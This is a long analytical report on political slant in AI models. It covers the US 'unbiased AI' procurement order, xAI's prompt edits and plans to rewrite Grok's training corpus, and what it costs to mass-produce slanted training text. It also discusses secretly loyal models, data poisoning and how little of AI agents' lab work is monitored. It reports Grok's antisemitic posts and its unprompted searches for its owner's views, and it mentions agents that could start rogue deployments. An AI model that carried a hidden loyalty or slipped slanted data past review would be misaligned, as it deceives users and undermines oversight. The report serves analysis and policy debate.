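The White House presents the order as a defence against developers who build their own politics into a product that others take to be objective. The exception for "readily accessible" judgments supports this reading. The risk is real, because an official who has a chatbot summarise research on policing cannot see the instructions or training behind the summary. If the developer has to publish them, the official can allow for any slant, and the government need not decide which opinions are correct.

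But the order is not even-handed about which opinions count as ideology. Its definition of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, which any rule on accuracy would forbid, but also incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists study both concepts, so a model that accurately reported their findings might seem to break the rule. At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC argue that a clause cannot coherently require neutrality while listing viewpoints it disfavours.

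Later documents partly address this objection. OMB left DEI out of its version of the principle, GSA removed it after March, and the Department of Energy's clause protects every party and viewpoint in the same terms. An administration of the other party could use that clause against a model with a progressive or conservative slant. But the order's definition still stands, and officials deciding what counts as ideological may well consult it.

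The four groups also contend that nobody can define or measure ideological neutrality in technical terms. That is too strong as a general claim. Fisher and colleagues think developers can approximate neutrality, and Stray's approval scores are one way to measure it. Prompt pairs test only whether a model treats two mirrored requests alike, and equal treatment can be inaccurate when, for example, one request rests on a false claim. None of these methods can settle every dispute, but an agency could pick one, publish it and hold vendors to the result.

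So far agencies have not done that, and much of the industry's criticism is about the missing standard. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, urged GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, wants the government to test models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. McSherry fears that officials could use the phrase to shut out companies whose content they dislike. If the government is concerned that vendors will train for any test they can see in advance, it could publish the method and scoring but keep some of the questions secret.

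Secret tests also give companies a reason to retrain their models. EPIC (2026) and three other groups warned in August that undefined principles and the government's own benchmarks could push developers to modify models to suit a particular administration. To be safe, a vendor that does not know the pass mark might move its model towards whatever the current president seems to want. EPIC names no developer that has retrained a model for this reason, though. Defenders of the order can point out that it tells OMB to "avoid over-prescription" and leave vendors room to comply in different ways, and that a company can decline to sell to the government. The second point is weaker for a company that relies on federal contracts.

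Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT told Will that GSA's final clause leaves "less opportunity for political weaponization", though an administration with an agenda could still read words like "objectivity" broadly. Jessica Tillipman, head of government procurement law studies at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to the removal of the "unbiased AI principles", calling the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. But GSA cannot repeal the order, which still directs agencies to buy only models that follow the principles.

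Many contractors object that they did not make the model. A trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, told GSA that companies reselling or running someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything such a model does. OMB had partly anticipated these objections, since Vought advises agencies to consider how much a reseller can find out or change. A duty of "reasonable efforts" also fits a reseller better than a duty to "ensure" neutrality.

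The constitutional argument depends on the difference between buying a product and controlling what its maker says. The First Amendment limits the government's power to dictate private speech but leaves it more freedom over what it pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government bar federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. A defender of the order can argue that an agency choosing a chatbot for its own staff has at least as much freedom, especially when the developer is free to sell any other model to everyone else.

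A critic of the order could cite *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made American groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution before they could receive federal money to fight AIDS. The government could decide what its own programme said, but the rule also controlled what the groups said outside it. The order may have the same defect because it covers how a model is "developed". Most developers sell versions of one model to all their customers, so the order could also affect what models say outside government use.

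*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) also partly supports the critics. The majority wrote that a state may not pursue its own idea of ideological balance by overriding a platform's choices about what to show. But the case concerned regulation of private platforms, not government purchases. In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the same protection covers choices that a company leaves to an AI system.

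A court would therefore probably ask what a vendor has to change. If a separate system prompt for federal users is enough, the condition affects only the product the government buys. If an agency insists on changes to the model itself, as the Department of Energy's clause may allow, the condition could also change what the vendor's other customers read, and the vendor would have a stronger case.

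## Grok: what its owner announced and what the company did

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, which Elon Musk founded and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought in February 2026, according to *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026). It came out in November 2023. Users of X, the social network Musk also controls, can tag it in a post to get a public reply. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes it as Musk's alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning.

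Musk announced in June 2025 that xAI would rewrite the text Grok learns from, but nearly all the political changes outsiders can confirm were made to Grok's system prompt.

| When | What happened | What it touched | How well documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | Prompt | Well: xAI confirmed it |
| 2025 | Human trainers told to challenge progressive answers | Post-training data | Poorly: one outlet's report |
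| May 2025 | "White genocide" replies | Prompt | Well: xAI confirmed it |
| June 2025 | Plan to rewrite the corpus | Training data, if xAI carried it out | Well for the plan, poorly for what followed |
| July 2025 | Instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased | Prompt | Very well: xAI published the text |
| July 2025 | Antisemitic posts | Prompt, by xAI's account | Fairly well: xAI named the lines it blamed |
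| July 2025 | Searches for Musk's own posts | Retrieval | Well: users saw the searches and xAI acknowledged them |
| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 promoted as "non-woke" | Unknown | Poorly: xAI gave no method |
| September 2026 | Release of Grok 4.7 | A larger base model | Poorly, as far as politics goes |

### The plan to rewrite the corpus

Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", then set out his plan in posts on X. xAI would use an improved Grok, which he thought of calling either 3.5 or 4, to rewrite human knowledge by "adding missing information and deleting errors", and would then retrain on the result. Axios quoted his reason: "Far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data." Any mistakes the first model made about what counts as an error would pass to the model trained on its text.

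On 21 June Musk also asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training, meaning things that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Many of the replies were false. Czopek lists claims that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths, and Axios found Holocaust denial among them. He had asked for true statements, so xAI may have discarded the false replies. InDaily's *What the Grok drama reveals about AI training* (2025) pointed out that nobody outside the company knew whether it had used any of the submissions or how it had checked them.

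Musk described the procedure in more detail that September, at an event run by the *All-In* podcast. He said that Grok takes a page, such as a Wikipedia article, and works out "what is true, partially true, false, or missing", then rewrites the page to remove false statements, correct half-true ones and add "missing context". TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* quotes him as saying that this also applies to books, PDFs and websites, and that it takes "a lot of inference compute", meaning that the model does a lot of computation on each page.

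Suppose Grok applies this to an encyclopedia article on carbon taxes. It corrects the year in which one country introduced its tax, which anyone can check. It rates "economists favour carbon taxes" as only partly true and adds "some" at the front. It then adds a paragraph on job losses in heavy industry as missing context. That paragraph might be accurate, but so might one on deaths from air pollution, and Grok has to select because no article can include everything. Adding "missing context" therefore gives the rewriter the most room to favour one political side.

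These remarks may not have been only about training data. TelecomLive presents them as a plan to clean up the text that Grok learns from. Fortune (2025) quoted them in an article about Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, and took them to describe how Grok answers users. According to PolitiFact, Musk said at the end of October that his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". That is good evidence of large-scale rewriting, but for an encyclopedia rather than for training data.

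### What xAI has disclosed about its training data

xAI disclosed neither its training datasets nor its training methods when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, as *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* noted. In August, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) briefly described the pretraining data, which consisted of public internet text, data that third parties produced for xAI, data from users or contractors, and "internally generated data". The company removed duplicates and used classifiers to filter the rest for quality and safety.

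"Internally generated data" could mean rewritten Wikipedia articles, or the mathematics problems, programming exercises and sample conversations that many developers have their models produce. Later model cards are no more specific. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) mentions only a "general purpose data corpus". The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists much the same sources as for Grok 4 and adds a midtraining stage "to improve specific knowledge and capabilities", without naming the subjects.

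The fullest account of Grok's training data is xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the company filled in to meet European Union rules. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and says that xAI's crawler collected pages from January 2024 to June 2026. xAI also confirms that it trains on synthetic data made with Grok and with internal models "for targeted training objectives". The summary does not mention a rewritten corpus. But the form required xAI to name only the models that produced the synthetic data, not to say how much they produced or what instructions they followed, so xAI could have given the same answers whether or not it had rewritten Wikipedia's political articles.

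The original plan was ambitious for a corpus of this size. The 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* equal less than a twentieth of Grok 4.5's text. Rewriting only the pages on history, politics and public health would cost far less, and would probably change the model's political answers more than rewriting product manuals would. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk dismissed from Twitter, told Axios that choosing data to suit one's goals would be "fairly expensive", but she did not rule out that xAI would try.

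xAI trains Grok on text that its own models wrote, but neither Musk's quoted remarks nor the company's documents for Grok 4, 4.20 and 4.5 identify a released version that was trained on the rewritten corpus he promised. Outside assessors have not been able to find out whether one exists either. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on openness, gives the company zero for disclosing where its synthetic data comes from and what it is for, and zero for disclosing the instructions it gives to people who write training data.

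### What xAI told its tutors

xAI calls these people "AI tutors". Futurism's *Fire in the Hole* put their number at about 1,500 employees and contractors in 2025, and their pay at $35 to $65 an hour. Tutors can shape a model's politics quite directly, because they write and rate the examples used in post-training.

In 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had told the tutors who review Grok's answers to challenge those on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics, according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*. If that is right, it is the most direct evidence that xAI built a political aim into Grok's training. Challenging a model's answers can make it more careful, but a company that wanted only that would also have its tutors challenge answers on nationalism and free markets, and Built In's summary lists only progressive topics. The evidence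 is still thin, since it rests on one outlet's account of internal instructions and does not show how many tutors followed them or how much they changed Grok's answers.

The instructions may also be out of date. *xAI cut Grok AI’s data team* (Gülen, 2025) reports that in September 2025 xAI laid off many of its general tutors and began hiring specialists in science and engineering. Futurism reported that at least nine senior members of the team had lost access to their accounts. In June 2026 an engineer from SpaceX's satellite-internet business became the team's new head. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) described the team's staff as hundreds of experts in subjects from finance to science. In one job advertisement, reproduced in Duke Capital Partners' *Human Data Manager*, xAI asks for someone to "shape Grok's behavior" through "targeted data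 work", wording that any AI developer could have used.

### Changes to the system prompt

The first documented political edit to Grok's prompt came in February 2025. Users who asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of misinformation and show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed this, blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025), and said Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

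The "white genocide" replies followed in May, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised edit. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Publishing the prompts made later edits much easier to document, although The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* warned that the company could still change Grok's answers on its servers without anyone seeing.

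The July 2025 edit was different because xAI published it as its own policy. On 4 July Musk announced that the company had "improved @Grok significantly". By the following Monday the prompt included instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that Grok could substantiate. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that a version from two months earlier had only warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media. One user got a reply, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental".

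On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. It praised Hitler as the person best suited to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI temporarily took it offline, and Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

Four days later xAI gave a fuller explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduced. Its engineers had run ablations, removing parts of the prompt to check whether the behaviour stopped, and they blamed three passages. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human". According to a New York Times report quoted in Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), the company said that these instructions were outdated and led Grok to mirror X users too closely.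 The instruction about media bias was not one of the three, so xAI's tests do not support blaming it for the posts, even though it appeared just before them.

Those tests, which xAI did not publish in full, also do not rule out a role for the training data. If Grok's posts stop when engineers delete a line, the line was necessary, but a model trained on different text might have followed the same line and merely been rude. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that Grok was trained partly on X posts, which contain plenty of conspiracy theories. If the X posts contributed, Grok probably inherited the slant from them, since nothing suggests that xAI added antisemitic text on purpose.

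Grok 4, released on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering. Fortune (2025) reported that after the launch xAI said it had "immediately investigated & mitigated" several problems. In tests by the news agency AFP, published by SpaceDaily, Grok mentioned Musk on some questions but not on most. One answer about New York's mayoral election included a warning that a candidate's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision". When AFP asked whether Grok had instructions to consult Musk, it answered that it did not. The prompt contained no such instruction, which counts against Techdirt's description of the hidden searches as "deliberate deception". A company that wanted Grok to repeat Musk's opinions would also be unlikely to have left it to search for them in view of the user.

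### The prompt as a remedy for bias

xAI also used the prompt to reduce political bias, or at least what it measured as bias. The Grok 4 model card describes a test with pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. Another model compared the two answers and scored the difference in tone as 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some or 1 for significant bias. Grok 4 averaged 0.36.

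xAI said that adding instructions to the system prompt "sharply" reduced political bias, and called such instructions its "primary safeguard" against this and other unwanted tendencies. So two months after Musk promised to fix Grok's politics by rewriting its training data, the company's main documented method was still the prompt. The model card gives no score for Grok without the instructions, so readers cannot tell how much they helped. The score also doesn't show which side the remaining bias favors, because a model that was always gentler on conservatives would get the same score as one that was always gentler on liberals.

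Prompts are easy to change but give imprecise control over a model's answers. According to FlowingData (2025), The New York Times found that by 11 July 2025 xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the survey questions and to the left on about a third.

System prompts may have become more powerful since then. xAI found that Grok 4.20 followed them more closely than earlier versions did. As a result, a prompt encouraging misuse produced violations in 32 percent of test cases, up from 20 percent for Grok 4.1. The company did not report a similar test with political instructions, and it left the political-bias test out of the Grok 4.20 card.

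### From Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.7

xAI nevertheless made politics a selling point of that version. In March 2026 a spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence" and that a "woke mind virus" had "lobotomized" every other major model, according to Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Musk posted screenshots in which Grok answered "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land. ChatGPT and Claude had said yes, and Google's Gemini had called the answer complex.

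The spokesperson said that xAI had "engineered" Grok "to pursue maximum truth", but did not say whether the engineers had changed the pretraining data, the post-training or the prompt. A change to any of these could produce a plain "No". The screenshots are also weak evidence of how Grok usually answers, because its owner chose them.

Later releases have focused more on office work than politics. Musk called Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, "maximally truth-seeking", but the company pitched it mainly for coding and carrying out tasks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed in August. SpaceXAI (2026), as xAI now also calls itself, describes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, so any political difference between the two would have to come from post-training or the prompt.

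The newest version, Grok 4.7, came out on 21 September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). It has a larger base model, the model produced by pretraining, according to BriefTea's *Grok 4.7 lands after two months of Musk teasing*. Training a new base model would have let xAI use a rewritten corpus, but the launch reports concern coding and office tasks.

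In October Musk said that the company's Grok Bot would also use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno. He said it would use "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome" (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Some of the bot's output will therefore come from a model whose training xAI does not control. Anthropic, which makes that model, is one of the rivals that xAI's spokesperson had called "lobotomized" seven months earlier.

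### The company's case

xAI's defence is that it is correcting a slant rather than imposing one. Musk accuses other developers of a political correctness that keeps their models from telling the truth and could even be "deadly", and wants xAI to have "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not", as Built In quotes him. In August 2026 he put the politics of AI models down to the views of the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI companies are based. He described Grok as "California plus Texas, so more centered", according to Basenor's *What Shapes Grok's Political Alignment?* (2026), a post on the blog of a shop for Tesla owners.

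This argument has some support. The open training data that Ceron and colleagues sampled leaned left, so a developer who simply trains on the web may well end up with a left-leaning model. Rewriting web pages is also normal practice. But the spokesperson's description of the rivals goes well beyond this evidence, and OpenAI rejects it. OpenAI told Fox News that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show any detectable political bias, though that figure comes from its own tests.

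The main difficulty is that Musk treats slant and error as the same problem. A left-leaning article can be accurate, and removing the errors from a collection of articles may not change its political balance. Grok is also an odd choice for finding errors, because it was trained on the same text that Musk calls garbage. If it learned errors from that text, it may "correct" pages that were right. xAI could avoid some of this by instructing Grok to give certain sources less weight, but the rewritten pages would then reflect the company's opinion of those sources.

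Musk's complaints suggest what he might count as an error. In July 2025 a user objected to Grok's claims that human activity drives climate change, that the police officer Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd, and that right-wing extremists commit more political violence than left-wing ones. Techdirt, which is openly hostile to Musk, reports that he replied with a sigh that trying to make Grok less "woke" too easily turned it into "mechahitler". Techdirt takes this as an admission that he wants Grok to reject facts, which is a harsh reading of a joking post about how hard the model is to adjust. Still, he appears to have accepted that the three claims needed fixing. The third depends partly on how researchers count attacks, but the first two are true, and a rewriting model could only "fix" them by making the text less accurate.

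## How few people can control what a model is taught

In 2025 xAI had about 1,500 tutors, so many people would see a political instruction to them, and one such instruction reportedly reached the press. Musk's plan to have Grok rewrite its own training text needed far fewer people. One engineer could write the instruction, run it on a collection of articles and add the results to the corpus. Whether that gives a few people real control depends on how much the rewriting costs and who could stop it.

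### What it costs to write for a model

Producing a large body of slanted text used to take many writers, but a few people can now do it with a language model. Suppose Veldonia's information ministry wants 100,000 articles about the orderly election. An official writes about a page, listing 20 approved statements such as "the count finished on time and without incident". A short program combines each statement with 100 subjects, from postal voting to the history of the electoral commission, and 50 formats, from news reports to exam answers. That makes 100,000 different requests, and a model answers each with a document of about 1,000 tokens.

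Grok 4.5 went on sale in July 2026 at $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million tokens written, according to Park. At those prices, a ministry that used 500-token requests to generate 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each would pay $100 for reading and $600 for writing. A million documents would cost $7,000.

Developers already expand short documents like this for purposes they disclose, as Kutasov and colleagues did with Anthropic's constitution. Whoever writes the short document loses some precision. If the document says to be "fair" to both parties without explaining how, the model that writes the examples fills in its own interpretation, which becomes part of the training data.

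Rewriting existing text costs more because the model also has to read it. For English Wikipedia, assume that:

- there are 7 million articles, roughly the current number
- the average article is 1,000 tokens long, or a little over 700 words
- each article goes to the model with a 500-token instruction
- the rewritten article is as long as the original
- the model costs what Grok 4.5 did at launch, with no discount.

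The model would then read 10.5 billion tokens for $21,000 and write 7 billion for $42,000, a total of $63,000. If it also reasoned for 2,000 tokens about each article, which providers usually charge for at the same rate as text it writes, the total would be $147,000. Giving it 20,000 tokens of source material to check each article against would add $280,000, bringing the total to $427,000. Hiring people to rewrite the articles at one an hour, for the $35 an hour that xAI's lowest-paid tutors earned, would cost $245 million and take about 3,900 working years.

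An owner with political aims could also skip articles on unrelated subjects, such as beetles and bridges. If 5 percent of the encyclopedia concerns politics, recent history and public health, the simplest version of the job would cost about $3,150.

At the same rate of $9 per million tokens of original text, rewriting Grok 4.5's whole training corpus of 10 trillion or more tokens would cost at least $90 million, or $210 million with reasoning. xAI would pay less because it runs its own model.

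These sums cover only the cost of writing the text. Whoever adds it doesn't have to pay for a training run, because the developer will train its next model anyway. Only training experiments can show whether that much text would change a model's answers.

### Who writes the rules and who approves the data

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, lists two lead authors, three other people, "several Claude models" and "many other contributors". Lawfare describes Amanda Askell, who leads the company's personality alignment team, as the primary author of the document, which is more than 20,000 words long.

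More people write OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final updates. The company does not say who these stakeholders are or how many must agree. OpenAI also collected views from more than 1,000 people worldwide and turned them into proposals. Its staff made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, deferring others and setting the rest aside.

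Even a named author may have no formal say over later versions. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi asks Anthropic to promise to at least consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model before any change, and to say so publicly if it overrules either.

Writing these documents is also different from controlling the training data. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety targets, allows the company to use further guidelines and training data without publishing them, as long as they fit the constitution. OpenAI describes how it approves the wording of the Model Spec, but not how it approves the data used to train models to follow it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which deals with catastrophic risks, requires the board to approve changes to the policy itself, but not to the constitution or the training data. An engineer working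 on the data might therefore have more influence over a model's answer to a particular political question than anyone who wrote the published principles.

### Hidden loyalties and concentrated power

People who want to seize power have usually needed the cooperation of many others, who could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check, because a small group could use AI systems in place of soldiers, officials and staff. These systems might be openly loyal to a leader or have hidden loyalties, or the group might have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Tampering with training data is one way to create a hidden loyalty, and Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) discusses research that might prevent it.

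A propaganda ministry needed the cooperation of writers, editors and printers, any of whom might stall or tell outsiders. A language model may refuse a blatant request for propaganda, but its developer can retrain it to comply.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) has a narrower definition, which also requires the loyalty to be hidden from other legitimate actors, including the developer. If an owner orders that a model favour the owner's businesses, and everyone on the training team knows but the public does not, the model is secretly loyal by the first definition but arguably not by the second.

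A slanted chatbot is a much milder problem than a model that schemes for its owner. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider ideological bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, because it shows up consistently and evaluators can find it by asking many political questions. Their argument is convincing for a broad leaning, but less so for a slant on one obscure election that nobody thinks to ask about. They also concede that developers struggle to remove a bias or trace it to particular training text. Without that trace, it can be hard to determine who is responsible, even when the slant is easy to see.

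There is little evidence that anyone has built a secret loyalty into a model in public use, though *AIs with Secret Loyalties* reports that researchers can already train such loyalties into open-weight models. The paper also mentions a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. This description matches Grok 4, which searched for Musk's posts, but that is a poor example of a hidden loyalty because users could see the searches.

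Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that models still lacked the awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf. That judgement may already be out of date. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) quote an assessment that AI agents inside frontier AI companies plausibly have the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, though those agents would be acting for themselves rather than for an owner.

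### An open policy, a private order and a lone employee

When a company publishes the values it trains its model to have, users can read them, criticise them or choose another product, even if only a few people wrote them. Musk's plan for Grok was only partly open, since he made the aim public but not the instructions for rewriting the training data.

An owner could instead tell staff to make the chatbot favour one candidate without changing the published policy. Banerjee and Aarne think executives deserve particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Staff may not see such an order as improper, since newspapers and broadcasters also enforce editorial lines, and Banerjee and Aarne note that the boundary between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred. But readers usually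 know a newspaper's politics, while the chatbot's users would be relying on a policy the company had stopped following.

An employee acting alone has no authority to give such orders and may face prosecution. Banerjee and Aarne still count junior researchers and engineers as a risk, because they work directly with the data and attract less attention than executives. xAI blamed unauthorised edits for two of the changes to Grok's prompt in 2025. Outsiders can't easily check such an explanation, and a company whose owner had privately ordered a change would have an obvious reason to offer it.

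### Would anyone notice?

Many employees may have access to a training corpus, but few read much of it. If Veldonia's 100,000 articles were part of a collection the size of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion documents, a person who read 4,000 documents at random would have about a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one of the articles. Colleagues are more likely to notice an unfamiliar source in the data records than a strange article in the corpus.

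AI agents are also taking over this work. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the leading companies are close to handing agents the execution of AI research, including generating and filtering pretraining data. They calculate that people review less than 0.01 percent of what the agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. These figures cover agents' work in general, not just work on training data. The monitors look for harmful or undesirable behaviour, so they might not flag an agent that faithfully followed its manager's instruction to slant the data.

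Some security measures reduce the number of witnesses further. Banerjee and Aarne recommend splitting data filtering between teams so that few insiders understand the whole process. They acknowledge that this concentrates power in those few people.

Employees can also leak an order or resign over it. The reported instructions to xAI's tutors show how hard it is to keep an order private when many people must carry it out. But the fewer people who know about an order, the lower the risk of a leak. If each person had a 2 percent chance of telling a journalist within a year, a leak would be almost certain among 1,500 people, while among five the chance would be about 10 percent. Leaks also depend on someone objecting, and employees who believe the web leans left may see a rewritten corpus as a correction.

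Customers are a weak check on developers who slant their models. A company that buys a model to write software may never ask it about an election. Some people want the slant, and xAI evidently hoped to attract them when it advertised Grok as "non-woke". Customers who care about slant can compare products. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and have staff use one to check another's work, which would help unless all the models shared a slant.

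A published specification gives outsiders a firmer standard to test a model against. If the developer promises objectivity in the specification and the model praises one party, anyone can point out the mismatch. OpenAI has released test scenarios that cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, and it reports that its newer models comply better than older ones.

However, the mismatch would not show what caused it, and OpenAI lists several possible innocent reasons. Training may lag behind the specification, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. It may also teach something by accident, miss unusual situations or generalise in unexpected ways. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but this promise does not cover training data. Anthropic allows itself up to 90 days after deploying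 a model to publish the version of the constitution used to train it, so until then the public could be testing the model against the wrong document.

### Safeguards and who they restrain

Banerjee and Aarne propose requiring more than one person to approve any change to a dataset. They also want developers to log every filter and alteration, and to record which model wrote each piece of synthetic text. They admit that these measures slow work down, which discourages companies from adopting them. The measures work much better against an employee than against an owner.

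| Safeguard | Open house policy | Owner's private order | Employee acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval of data changes | Keeps unapproved data out, but does not question the policy | Weak if the owner can overrule or replace the second person | Strong, unless the two collude |
| Logs of data changes | Let reviewers compare the data with the policy | Useful only if someone independent of the owner reads them | Strong, though often after the event |
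| Outside audit | Can confirm that training follows the policy | Strong if auditors see the data and can publish | Fairly strong, depending on how much they check |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps if the company departs from the policy | Strong if someone who knows is willing to speak | Helps if a colleague notices |

After the "white genocide" episode, xAI promised a review process for changes to Grok's prompt. Neither Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* nor OpenAI's account of the Model Spec sets out a two-person rule for training data.

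In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reports that it reviewed a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with its published constitution. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely, and a later re-run also flagged nothing. These results are mildly reassuring, but the company was checking itself, left out pretraining, and aimed only to catch egregious conflicts that Claude could detect.

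Anthropic plans to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027 and to use AI to search them for signs of tampering by insiders, attackers or AI systems. If the records cover changes to training data in enough detail, an employee would find it much harder to slip in text unnoticed. Whether an owner would also find it harder would depend on who outside management could read the records.

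Anthropic uses outside audits and whistleblower protections, but for a narrower purpose. About once a year, it commissions a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, though not whether the results were good. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. The policy concerns catastrophic risks, so it probably wouldn't cover a complaint that a manager had slanted the training data on taxation.

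In the same document, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO" once AI can automate research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. But Anthropic does not commit to adopting them on its own, and they are meant to prevent catastrophic harm, not political slant. An owner who can overrule the second approver and decide who reads the logs could still change the training data, unless the staff told to do it refused or made the order public.

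## Experiments that train models on political text

Rewriting political articles is cheap, but it gives an owner influence only if it changes the answers of a model trained on them. Researchers can check this by training copies of one open-weight model on different texts. In 2023 David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, showed that a model's politics could be changed on purpose. He built RightWingGPT by fine-tuning an existing model, which means giving it a short round of extra training, so that it gave conservative answers. Researchers have since compared versions of a model more carefully and studied how far a slant spreads.

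In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) trained models on encyclopedia articles, much as Waight and colleagues had trained Llama 2 on state-scripted Chinese news. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on partisan answers to survey questions. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained models on sports team preferences instead of political text.

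| Study | Models | Training text | Measure | Change | Spread to untrained topics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbouanani and colleagues | Qwen3, with 8 and 32 billion parameters | 52,304 political articles from Wikipedia or Grokipedia | How much more often the model accepts left-wing users' arguments than right-wing users' | Gap 14.4 and 8.5 points lower with Grokipedia than with Wikipedia | Not tested |
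| Zhang and colleagues | Four Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters | Right-leaning answers on one of six topics, roughly 1,000 per topic | Answers classed as left (-1) or right (+1), then averaged | Typically 0.5 to 0.85 on other topics, for the largest model | Yes |
| Terry | Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters | 98 or 99 answers naming a favourite sports team | Nine political ratings from 0 to 9 | Large on several questions, in no consistent direction | Yes, since no training topic was political |

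### Wikipedia against Grokipedia

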